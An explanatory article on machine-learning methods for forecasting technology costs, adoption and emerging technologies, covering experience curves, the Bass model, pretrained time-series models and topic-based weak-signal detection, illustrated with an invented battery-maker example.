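# Machine-learning forecasts of technology and market change in organisations

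## What are strategic foresight and technology forecasting, and where does machine learning enter?

Strategic foresight is how an organisation anticipates possible futures and prepares for them. Technology forecasting is the narrower task of predicting a technology's performance, cost, spread or emergence. Companies use both to set research budgets, plan products and license other people's inventions, and governments use them to plan infrastructure, regulation and defence. The modern practice has military roots. In 1945 the US Army Air Forces produced *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of coming technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires. For a long time forecasters relied mainly on such panels and on curves fitted to past data.

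In machine learning, a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. Organisations now use it to read patents in bulk, to sort lists of candidate technologies and, since the arrival of large language models (LLMs), to estimate the probability of future events. An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text and can read, reason and write in ordinary language.

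### Forecasts and foresight

Imagine a company that makes lithium-ion batteries for cars. Its managers fear being undercut by batteries based on sodium, which is far more plentiful than lithium. They could ask an analyst for a forecast. Using invented figures, the analyst might put a 30% probability on sodium-ion cells holding at least a tenth of the car-battery market by the end of 2030, or predict that the cells will cost $50 per kilowatt-hour by then. After 2030, anyone can judge these forecasts against the actual market share and price.

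In foresight work on the same worry, the managers would instead sketch several scenarios: one where sodium takes the cheap end of the market, one where lithium prices collapse and nobody adopts sodium, and one where trade barriers split the market by region. Then they would ask how their present plan fares in each. They might pay extra for a production line that can handle both chemistries because it does tolerably well in all of these scenarios, and they could choose it without deciding which scenario is most likely.

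Government guides make the same distinction. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019) defines strategic foresight as "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making" and contrasts it with forecasting, which it says tries to predict a single correct version of the future. That is a little unfair to forecasters who work with probabilities, since a 30% forecast for sodium leaves 70% for other outcomes. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK's Government Office for Science, gives a better reason for the distinction. Most forecasting models project historical trends forward using a fixed view of how the whole system operates, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the system changes. The manual illustrates this with a "cone of plausibility", in which a central line shows what happens if current trends continue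 and the cone around it widens with distance from the present. The battery maker's price forecast sits on or near the central line, so it would be of little use if cities stopped people from owning cars.

This breadth makes foresight hard to evaluate. Only one future happens, so a manager who prepared for four cannot easily show that the preparation was worth the money. GO-Science concedes that it "will be hard" to prove afterwards that a futures project caused a better decision.

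Some researchers want to combine strategic foresight and forecasting. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose building scenarios and then attaching probabilities to them. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, starts with the forces of change that are most uncertain and matter most to a policy, and links them to questions that forecasters can answer. If the battery maker's sodium scenario depends on expensive lithium, the managers can ask forecasters for the probability that lithium will cost more than a stated price next December, and track how it changes.

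Strategy scholars sometimes use "strategic foresight" to mean what we called forecasting skill above, which can confuse readers. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), for example, uses the term for the capacity to judge uncertain, high-stakes business outcomes accurately before they unfold. A program could be very good at this and still not help anyone imagine a future that nobody had asked about.

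### Weak signals, horizon scanning and tech mining

The battery maker can ask about sodium only because its managers have heard of it. The usual starting point for thinking about a chemistry they have never come across is Ansoff (1975), *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, which observed that most of the firms caught unprepared by the oil crisis of the early 1970s already had modern forecasting and planning systems. H. Igor Ansoff, a mathematician who became one of the founders of strategic management, thought that such systems depend on strong signals, which are visible and concrete. He urged firms to respond earlier, to weak signals, defined as "imprecise early indications about impending impactful events" (quoted in Uskali, 2005, *Paying Attention to Weak Signals*).

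Ansoff described five stages of knowledge. A firm senses a threat or opportunity, then learns its source, then its concrete shape, then what responses are possible, and finally can forecast how a response will turn out. For the battery maker, the sequence might begin with a supplier's remark that a competitor has cut its lithium orders and end, years later, with a costed plan for a sodium plant. A firm that waits for the last stage risks being surprised, but the information in the early stages is too vague to plan on. Ansoff proposed that firms commit more as they learn more, so the supplier's remark would justify only some inexpensive monitoring.

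The idea of weak signals has been in use for a long time despite its thin foundations. Holopainen and Toivonen (2012), in *Weak signals*, say that it originally lacked an accurate definition, and Uskali points out that Ansoff presented no research results to support it. van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub (2018), in *Mental Models of the Environment Particular to Weak Signal Analysis*, argue that a signal's weakness depends on the observer. A well-developed trend looks weak to someone who knows little about it, and an obscure one looks strong to someone who can fit it to existing knowledge. An electrochemist may find nothing new in a paper on sodium cathodes that would surprise a finance director. This complicates automation because a program lacks an observer's background knowledge. Its designers have to choose a measurable substitute for weakness, such as how rare a term is or how fast its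 use is growing, and that measure may not capture the weakness they meant to detect.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search of many sources for weak signals. In the version GO-Science teaches, an organisation recruits scanners from varied backgrounds, picks sources outside its normal reading (foreign newspapers, trade journals, researchers' blogs), and has each scanner write a short note every week on something that might matter. Workshop participants then place the findings on a grid of likelihood and impact, and the team writes up the four to eight most important forces of change. Ten scanners produce about 60 notes in six weeks, while programs can search far more documents than that. In its manual, GO-Science suggests that AI systems can help gather the basic information, but also says that scanning relies on some intuition and insight.

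Tech mining applies text mining and counting to scientific papers, patents and similar records to inform decisions about technology. In *Tech mining*, Porter, Zhang and Newman (2024) say that its basic output shows who is doing what, where and when, but that explaining how and why takes further human insight. Their worked example resembles the battery maker's problem. SKF, a Swedish industrial company, wanted to know how hybrid and electric vehicles were likely to develop. Analysts used patents to map the vehicles' main subsystems and identified the leading universities working on each. Experts at a workshop then split into groups to consider three market segments and three regions, and substantially revised the analysts' first chart of possible paths. They noted, for example, that urban drivers' wants differ markedly from the needs of long-range trucking.

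### The data

These methods draw on two kinds of data. Structured data are numbers or codes in fixed fields, such as prices, sales, patent counts and investment in start-ups. Unstructured data are mostly prose, such as scientific papers, patent texts, news and transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss results with investors. A single document can supply both. For example, a patent contains text explaining how the invention works, along with a filing date, a list of citations and a code from the Cooperative Patent Classification, a shared scheme that lets analysts compare patents across jurisdictions.

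A program has to turn text into numbers before it can use it in a calculation. The older method is to count words. A newer one is to compute an embedding for each text, which is a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Two papers on sodium-ion cells can then have similar embeddings even if only one uses the term "Na-ion".

Different records also cover different stages of a technology's development. Academic papers often represent early exploration, while patents typically reflect attempts to make discoveries deployable, according to *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025). Sales figures come later still, so the battery maker gets its cleanest numbers when the rival is already on sale, and the earlier evidence is mostly text.

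### Four tasks for machine learning

The oldest task is to extrapolate a series that someone has already chosen to track. The program receives past values, such as the yearly price of sodium-ion cells, and predicts future ones.

Detection starts without such a decision. The program searches papers, patents or company documents for something emerging, such as a cluster of articles that share an unfamiliar vocabulary and have begun to cite one another. This task is the closest of the four to Ansoff's problem. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody has a full list of what the program should have found.

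In classification and ranking, people supply the candidates and the program sorts them. The battery maker might supply 1,000 recent patents and ask which will become influential. Analysts have long measured a patent's influence by counting how often later patents cite it, but *Dynamic technology impact analysis* (2024) explains that a young invention has not had time to collect citations. Researchers therefore train models on older patents, whose citation counts they know, to predict the later count from features that are available early. Programs can also rank ventures. For example, Csaszar and colleagues had LLMs rank 30 crowdfunding projects by how much money they would raise.

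The remaining task is to answer a stated question about the future, usually with a probability. A good question leaves no room for argument about the answer. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The question comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The tournament's questions were generally about events between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The battery maker's question about 2030 is much more distant. Writing such questions, and deciding afterwards how each came out, is laborious. Earlier attempts to automate the job relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices, which limited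 the variety of questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system in which LLMs both write the questions and decide how they came out.

### How to score the answers

A forecast that extrapolates a series is easy to score. If it predicts a price of $50 and the actual price is $60, it is about 17% too low. Probabilities, rankings and lists of alerts need other measures.

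The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Suppose the battery maker's analyst gave 80% to a sodium-ion factory opening, 30% to the lithium price doubling and 60% to a rival launching a product, and only the factory opening happened. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is 0.16. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the analyst had given the product launch 90%, its squared error would have been 0.81. Scores from different studies are not always comparable, because the original Brier score, which AI Impacts reports that the IARPA tournament used, adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately and so is twice as large on a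 yes-or-no question.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an analyst gives 70% to each of ten events, about seven should happen. With only ten, luck could easily produce five or nine, so a fair check needs many forecasts. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose three of ten new chemistries reach the market. An analyst who gives each one the base rate (how often the outcome occurs in a comparable group) of 30% has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. A colleague who gives 60% to five chemistries, including all three successes, and 0% to the other five is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.12. Only the colleague's forecasts help managers decide which chemistries to focus on.

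Rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the real one, from 1 for identical orders through 0 for no relation to −1 for exact reversal. For example, an analyst might rank five start-ups 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when they actually finish 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's version, the most common, adds up the squared differences in rank, here 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. The correlation is then 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. The same performance can also be expressed as the number of pairs the analyst put in the right order, which is eight out of ten.

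Precision and recall suit tasks in which a program flags a few items out of many. Suppose it flags 20 of the 1,000 patents as future breakthroughs, and 16 of the 1,000 become breakthroughs, including 8 of those it flagged. Precision, the share of flagged items that were right, is 8/20, or 0.40. Recall, the share of breakthroughs that the program caught, is 8/16, or 0.50. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.44. Plain accuracy would overstate the program's skill. It classified 980 of the 1,000 patents correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would have classified 984 correctly. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the battery maker, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's afternoon while a missed chemistry could lose the company its market.

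Any of these scores can come from a backtest, in which a method "predicts" events whose outcomes researchers already know, such as 2024 battery sales from data up to 2020. Leakage, meaning information about the outcome that reaches the model, can inflate the result. In a prospective test, researchers record the predictions before anyone knows the outcome, then wait for it. Csaszar and colleagues did this with crowdfunding projects that were still raising money.

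## How is a technology's future extrapolated from past numbers?

Forecasters extended past trends with simple curves long before machine learning. These curves are still hard to beat when the historical record is short, as it usually is for a technology, so a learned model is worth using only if it outperforms them.

### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for the broader claim that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

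cost after t years = cost today × e^(−gt)

If g is 0.10, cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves in about seven years.

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying aircraft. In Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output (everything made so far) doubles:

cost = A × (cumulative output)^(−w)

Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* fits the law to space launches and finds that a 1% increase in the total payload ever launched was associated with a 0.34% fall in cost per kilogram. That makes w about 0.34, so the cost fell by about 21% with each doubling.

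The choice of law matters to the battery maker. If sodium-ion cells follow Moore's law, they will get cheaper over time, however many are made. Under Wright's law, they get cheaper only as factories make more of them, so a government subsidy for sodium-ion plants would make the cells a threat sooner.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, to find out which law forecasts better. In backtests of six proposed laws, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The records covered only 10 to 39 years, so an extra parameter mostly let the curve fit noise. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies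 as between laws.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because cumulative output tends to grow exponentially. If the log of cumulative output grows by 0.30 a year and w is 0.34, Wright's law implies that log cost falls by 0.34 × 0.30, or about 0.10 a year, which is Moore's law with g = 0.10. Nagy and colleagues found that this relationship held closely across their data.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared the two laws again, using 51 technologies, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* The laws performed similarly, even though the test favoured Wright's law by assuming that the forecaster already knew future output. Their mathematics explains this result, because estimating w precisely requires output growth that varies a great deal from year to year, and in most of these records it was smooth.

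Accurate forecasts of past costs cannot show whether more production lowers costs, because lower prices may also increase production by attracting buyers. They therefore leave open whether subsidising production would reduce costs. Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts. They see a use for Wright's law in comparing policies, provided that experience does cause costs to fall.

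### How quickly the errors grow

A cost forecast is of little use for planning without an estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated this error by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm changes from its previous value by an average amount plus a random shock. The effect of a bad year therefore persists, whereas it would fade if costs always returned to a fixed trend line.

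In their simplest version, the variance of the error in forecast log cost is

K²(T + T²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, T is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term, K²T, comes from future shocks. The second, K²T²/m, comes from error in the estimated trend. It grows with T² because an error in the trend puts the forecast further off each year.

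If a technology's log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, the expected fall over the next ten years is 10 × 0.10 = 1.0, so the predicted cost is e^(−1), or 37% of today's. With K = 0.15 and m = 20, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.3375, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58. The range within one standard deviation of the prediction runs from e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or from about 21% to 66% of today's cost. If the formula is right, the true cost should be within that range about two times in three.

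A new technology has a shorter record. With only five past changes and everything else the same, the band widens to between 16% and 84%.

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on past data, making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only the latest six years of costs available at that point and extended up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. The researchers attributed this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, and added a term for the carry-over, set at 0.63 to match the observed errors. With that value, their fuller formula widens the 20-year example's band to about 17% to 80%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the technology will be no cheaper in ten years rises from about 4% to about 10%.

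Using more history reduced the errors about as much as expected if trends are stable. But the sample favours stable trends, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to remove. Their error bands cover the trend breaks that occurred among the remaining 53, but are of little use for a technology that never gets cheaper. The battery maker cannot yet tell whether sodium-ion cells will be such a technology.

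### Solar power: the trend and the official scenario

The worked example uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K and the annual fall for solar panels, which cost $256 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Based on 33 years of changes, they expected the decline of roughly 10% a year to continue, with about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Nagy and colleagues had made a similar forecast from data up to 2009, even though solar costs had recently been rising. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents.

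Official bodies and industry experts usually judge what is technically and politically achievable instead of extrapolating from past numbers. Their record is hard to check, and Farmer and Lafond point out that cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. For solar, they compared past growth with a scenario from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year over three decades and supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy. If that growth continued, solar would reach 20% of all energy in 2027. The agency's high-renewables scenario had solar panels generating 16% of electricity in 2050, a figure it had recently raised from 11%. Since electricity used only about 40% of the world's primary energy, the gap was wider than the difference between 20% and 16%.

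The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because a scenario is not a forecast. The trend also becomes implausible if extended for another five years, with solar supplying all of the world's energy in about 2032. Actual growth has since been faster than the scenario and slower than the trend. Farmer and Lafond presented the growth figure as a rough extrapolation without error bands, and warned that production departs from exponential growth more readily than cost does. Costs can keep falling by 10% a year for a very long time, but sales growth is limited by the number of customers.

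### Adoption curves and the size of the market

The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, describes how growth slows as customers run out. It divides buyers into innovators, who buy on their own initiative, and imitators, who buy because others have. If N people have adopted so far and M eventually will, then

new adopters per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

The coefficient p sets the pull of innovation and q the pull of imitation. The first bracket grows as adopters accumulate, while the second shrinks as the remaining customers dwindle, so total adoption traces an S-shaped curve. Starting from zero, the share of the final market reached after t years is

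N/M = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

A company planning a factory mostly wants to know M, and early sales say almost nothing about it. Multiplying out the brackets shows why:

new adopters per year = pM + (q − p)N − qN²/M

While N is small, the last term is tiny. The data then reveal only the product pM and the difference q − p. A market four times as large with a quarter of the innovation coefficient produces almost the same early sales. Here are two invented markets with q = 0.4, where p is 0.002 in the smaller and 0.0005 in the larger:

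| Total adopters after | Final market of 10 million | Final market of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 3 years | 115,000 | 116,000 |
| 5 years | 312,000 | 317,000 |
| 10 years | 2.1 million | 2.5 million |
| 20 years | 9.4 million | 31.6 million |

After five years the totals differ by about 2%, which ordinary noise in sales figures would hide.

In *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) proved that such trouble comes from the data, though forecasters had blamed their fitting methods. An estimator that is right on average and uses only the adoption record needs at least on the order of M^(2/3) adopters to give a useful estimate of M, the market's final size. For a market of a million, that is roughly 10,000 adopters, or 1% of the market. Reaching that 1% can still take a long time, because when imitation drives growth, adoption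 rises exponentially and most of the waiting comes at the start. Getting from one adopter to 10,000 takes four tenfold increases, and getting to a million takes six. This is the intuition behind their main result, that in such markets nobody can estimate the final size until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions. On Amazon products, with reviews standing in for sales, the errors followed the pattern that the theory predicts.

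Other attempts to fit the model to early data have produced poor forecasts. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass curve fitted to early home-solar adoption missed later quarters by 47% on average, while a model of households' decisions about when to buy missed by 16%. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) used a related curve to estimate a country's eventual solar market at about 3 gigawatts, barely more than was already installed and well below the government's minimum target.

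Baek and colleagues' proof still allows forecasters to use outside information about M, the final market size. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, did so for privately owned electric cars in Germany. They found that their records, which ran to January 2026, were not enough to estimate M, so they assumed it was 41 million, on the view that most private cars will eventually be electric. They took starting estimates of p and q from earlier products and updated them as German registrations came in. Other choices of M gave similar forecasts up to 2040, because new adoptions would still be years from their peak, which they expected around 2056. An insurer could therefore use the forecast to set prices for the next decade, but a firm deciding how many charging stations Germany will ultimately need would mostly be relying on the assumed value of M.

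Maier and Scherer also had to discard their data from before July 2020, when sales suddenly sped up. The government increased its subsidy for buyers at the same time, and the Bass model has no term for subsidies.

### Learning from many series at once

The laws above use one short series at a time, although Farmer and Lafond pooled technologies to measure forecast errors. Machine learning can take pooling further by fitting one model to thousands of related series, so that each helps forecast the others.

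The best-known tests of this idea are the M competitions, named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis, in which entrants forecast the same sets of real time series. The winner of M4, held in 2018, combined exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favours recent values) with a neural network. In M5, held in 2020, entrants forecast daily sales of Walmart products, and the winner used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether last week's sales exceeded 50. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. For time series, the inputs are typically recent values, rolling averages and the position in the calendar. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) uses this set-up for its tree-based baseline.

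Retail sales suit this method well because thousands of products respond to the same weekends, holidays and price cuts, so the model has many examples of each pattern. Technology costs offer much less to learn from. They don't follow the same kind of seasonal pattern, and Farmer and Lafond's entire collection had 53 usable series, many with only 10 to 20 yearly values.

Learned models also need enough training to beat very simple rules. *SynForecast* (2026) compared a small neural network and an ensemble of boosted trees with classical methods at five data frequencies, using short and long histories. Classical methods had the lowest error in nine of the ten settings. An automatic form of exponential smoothing was best in seven, and a "seasonal naive" rule, which repeats the value from the previous cycle, was best in two. The learned models ran without tuning, which may have reduced their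 accuracy, and longer training nearly closed one of the gaps.

### Pretrained time-series models

In a newer approach, developers train a large neural network on a vast collection of time series, and users apply it to a new series without further training, much as people use an LLM on a document it has never processed. Google released its latest such model, TimesFM-3, on August 31, 2026. It has 330 million parameters, and its training data contain more than a trillion values, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. The model divides a history into blocks of 32 values and returns nine percentiles for each future step, so the user gets a range as well as a central forecast.

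Such models look very strong on public benchmarks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three pretrained models each beat every listed statistical and neural baseline on GIFT-Eval, a widely used collection of test series. But leakage, where test data also appears in a model's training data, may inflate such results. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 of these models, which found that only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

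Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this by generating 7,200 new series from nine known processes. They compared TimesFM-3 with classical methods, including ARIMA, which predicts from a series' recent values and forecast errors. Over 12 steps, TimesFM-3 was the most accurate in 16 of 36 settings, and classical methods were in the other 20. TimesFM-3's main advantage was reliability. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in a setting, while every classical method reached at least 2.2 times in at least one setting.

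The classical methods failed worst on two years of monthly data, which gave the automatic methods too little history to fit a seasonal pattern. The results were similar on real series. When the researchers cut 1,000 monthly series from M4 down to their last 24 values, TimesFM-3's error was about 5% below that of the best classical method and 11% below ARIMA's. With full histories, TimesFM-3 no longer beat the best classical method, and it ranked level with the entries placed fifth to seventh in M4 in 2018.

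They also tested the methods on outcomes later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. Each method forecast 101 macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026. ARIMA had the lowest average error, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is the typical past error of the seasonal naive rule, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.61. The difference was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3's average was raised mainly by large errors on a few series, such as short-term interest rates, where it extended the cuts of 2024 much too far.

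The most worrying result for technology forecasting concerns S-curves, which grow quickly and then level off. Ebrahim and colleagues generated such series with a plateau near 200 and tested three pretrained models on forecasting 48 steps ahead from the plateau. All three predicted a decline. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step, and an older version's fell to 98. Repeating the last value would have cut TimesFM-3's error by almost nine-tenths. The researchers could not establish why this happened, but a company that trusted such a forecast might abandon a mature product just as its sales became steady.

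None of these tests used yearly technology costs, so they offer only indirect guidance on the battery maker's problem. Twenty annual prices would not fill one of TimesFM-3's blocks. Its results on 24-month histories suggest that it is worth running beside a random walk with drift, especially for forecasts a few steps ahead. However, if early sales fit a final market of 10 million buyers as well as one of 40 million, a pretrained model's forecast can lean towards one of them only because of the series it was trained on. Those series include page views and search trends, which may be poor guides to how car makers adopt a new battery.

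More closely matched examples should help. *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a model on the adoption curves of comparable earlier products and tested it on newly released LLMs, forecasting five days of adoption from the first five. The earlier curves were especially useful when the new product had little history. The battery maker could try something similar with past battery chemistries, but there have been far fewer of them than LLM releases, and someone would still have to decide which ones sodium resembles.

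## How do programs detect emerging technologies in papers, patents and company texts?

Analysts can only draw a trend curve for a technology that someone has already chosen to follow. Before a program can look for new technologies, its designers have to define what counts as emerging.

### What makes a technology "emerging"

Many designers of these programs use the definition that the science-policy researchers Rotolo, Hicks and Martin proposed in *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015). They compared 12 earlier definitions and drew five attributes from them. An emerging technology is radically novel, grows relatively fast, and is coherent enough to count as its own field. It could also have a prominent impact, but its future is still uncertain and ambiguous. The earlier definitions mentioned impact most often, although it takes the longest to observe. Nine of the 12 included it, while only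 two included novelty.

The attributes of an emerging technology peak at different times. At first the technology is very novel, but it has few papers, no settled community of specialists and almost no effect. By the time papers and patents multiply and specialists hold regular conferences, it is likely to be less novel because other new approaches have appeared. A program that counts documents therefore works best after the technology has lost some of its novelty.

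Rotolo and colleagues see little that a program can measure when a technology first emerges. Papers and patents cannot yet show fast growth, and they are of limited use for judging novelty, so the researchers recommend reading news articles, editorials and reviews in which specialists explain why something is new. Coherence becomes measurable once there are enough documents to compare. Impact lies mostly in the future, so programs need a substitute. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022) describes a definition that replaces prominent impact with scientific impact, which citations can approximate. Citations could mislead a battery maker, however, because chemists may cite a cathode material hundreds of times without anyone learning to manufacture it cheaply.

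An old technology can be radically new when it enters another field, as wireless communication repeatedly was. It began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves, later reached lighthouses that telegraph wires could not, then carried voices and eventually data. A program that searches for unfamiliar words could easily miss such moves between fields.

### From documents to topics

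Most detection programs begin with a search. In *WISDOM*, Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2024) looked for emerging research in underwater sensing, which navies use to detect submarines. Experts wrote a query for Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and it returned 9,046 papers published from 2004 to 2021. The team joined each title to its abstract, removed punctuation and very common words, and reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, so that "sensors" matched "sensor".

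The program then sorts the documents into topics that nobody has listed in advance. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method from 2003, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. For example, a paper might be 70% battery chemistry and 30% X-ray imaging, and the chemistry topic would give high probabilities to "cathode" and "electrolyte". The program starts with rough estimates of the mixtures and word probabilities, then adjusts them until they account well for the words in the documents. The analyst has to choose the number of topics beforehand. If that number is too low, a handful of papers on a new cathode will fall under a general battery topic instead of forming their own.

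BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst introduced in 2022, groups documents by their embeddings instead of their word counts. A language model turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second program shortens these lists in a way meant to keep similar documents close together. A clustering program then finds dense groups of documents and makes each group a topic, so the analyst does not have to choose the number of topics in advance. BERTopic describes each topic with words that are common inside it and rare elsewhere.

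The clustering program leaves out documents that have no close neighbours. This keeps topics tidy, but it may also leave out the first paper on a new idea. *BERTrend* (Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean, 2024) reduced the problem by letting as few as two documents form a topic, the smallest size the program allows, but this produces a great many tiny topics.

### How much trust do four papers deserve?

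Suppose such a program finds a topic on a new sodium cathode. It has 4 papers in the first year, then 9, 20 and 45. Battery research as a whole is growing by 20% a year, so the program should track the topic's share of the field as well as its number of papers. With an invented field of 10,000 papers in the first year, the figures are:

| Year | Papers on the topic | Papers in the field | Topic's share |
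|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.040% |
| 2 | 9 | 12,000 | 0.075% |
| 3 | 20 | 14,400 | 0.139% |
| 4 | 45 | 17,280 | 0.260% |

The number of papers rises 11.25-fold while the field grows 1.2³ = 1.728-fold, so the topic's share rises 11.25/1.728, or about 6.5-fold.

The battery maker would most like to know in the first or second year, when the evidence is weak. If the topic were only keeping pace with its field, it would average 4.8 papers in the second year. Assuming that papers appear independently, luck would produce nine or more about 6% of the time, so a program following 1,000 such topics would raise about 56 false alarms that year. By the third year, luck is a very poor explanation, since a topic that kept pace would reach 20 papers only about three times in a million. The size of the rise remains uncertain even after the fourth year. Because the count started at only four papers,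 a 95% confidence interval for the growth in share runs from about 2.4-fold to 25-fold.

Papers do not really appear independently. Four on the same topic may all come from one laboratory or from a journal's special issue. Four from separate laboratories deserve more trust than four from one, so it is worth checking who wrote them before reacting to the count.

The first year's count may also depend on hindsight. If a program sorts all four years of papers together, the 45 papers from the last year largely define the topic, and the program adds early papers that resemble them. An analyst working in the first year might have found the same four papers scattered among other topics. Ebadi and colleagues sorted all 18 years of their papers together, while Boutaleb and colleagues sorted each period separately and then matched its topics to earlier ones.

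### Deciding when to raise an alarm

Ebadi and colleagues mapped each topic by its average share of papers and its growth, with a separate map for each of three six-year periods. A growing topic counted as a weak signal if its share was below average and as a strong signal if its share was above average. Of 73 topics, 18 were weak signals in at least one period. Fifteen of those emerged in the first two periods and so had time to develop, but none later became a strong signal.

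The topics themselves give further reason for doubt. The weak signals include "Canadian Navy" and "China's Military Modernization", which are not technologies. The Chinese military topic contained 26 papers, and its leading keywords for 2015 were "chick", "parent" and "young". Three of the five strong signals had 14 papers or fewer over the 18 years. Ebadi and colleagues present the system as an objective aid to experts, but experts still have to discard much of its output.

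BERTrend is designed for continuous monitoring. Its three authors list an affiliation with RTE, which runs France's electricity transmission network. For each new batch of documents, the program finds topics and compares them with those it already has. It merges two topics if their similarity is at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means their embeddings point in the same direction. Each topic has a popularity score that rises with every new document and decays faster the longer none arrive.

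BERTrend then ranks recent popularity scores. It treats a topic in the lowest tenth as noise and one above the median as a strong signal. Topics in between are weak signals if their popularity is rising and noise if it is falling. These thresholds are relative, so the program will usually find some weak signals even when nothing important is starting. On *New York Times* articles, it found about 10 to 20 weak signals at each two-day step.

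The developers tested BERTrend on famous past cases. It classed attention models, the forerunners of the transformer design behind today's LLMs, as a weak signal before June 2017 and a strong one soon afterwards. In the newspaper articles, it picked out COVID-19 in mid-January 2020, and 12 days sooner when the researchers gave it a broad topic to watch, "Diseases, Outbreaks, Illnesses, Viruses". The improvement came from a person choosing the topic, and the battery maker could do the same with "cheap alternatives to lithium".

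These cases show that BERTrend can detect topics that later become important, but not how many of the other topics it flagged never became important. Boutaleb and colleagues acknowledge that weak signals and noise behave very similarly, and that they knew of no accepted benchmark for measuring success.

### The European Commission's list of weak signals

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, runs a much larger search. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025) presents 221 signals that the JRC detected during 2024. The JRC's software built a dictionary of terms from about 11 million papers published between 2015 and 2021, then searched Scopus for papers on each term published since 1996. It ranks terms by "activeness", the share of those papers that appeared in the latest three years, 2021 to 2023. If the four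 years in the sodium example were 2020 to 2023, the topic would score 74/78, or 95%.

A term with only three papers, all of them recent, would score 100%, so the JRC also filters by the number of papers. Staff then remove misspellings and conference names, and check whether a seemingly new technology is an old one with a new name. Eulaerts and colleagues call this work tedious but consider it unavoidable with a sensitive method.

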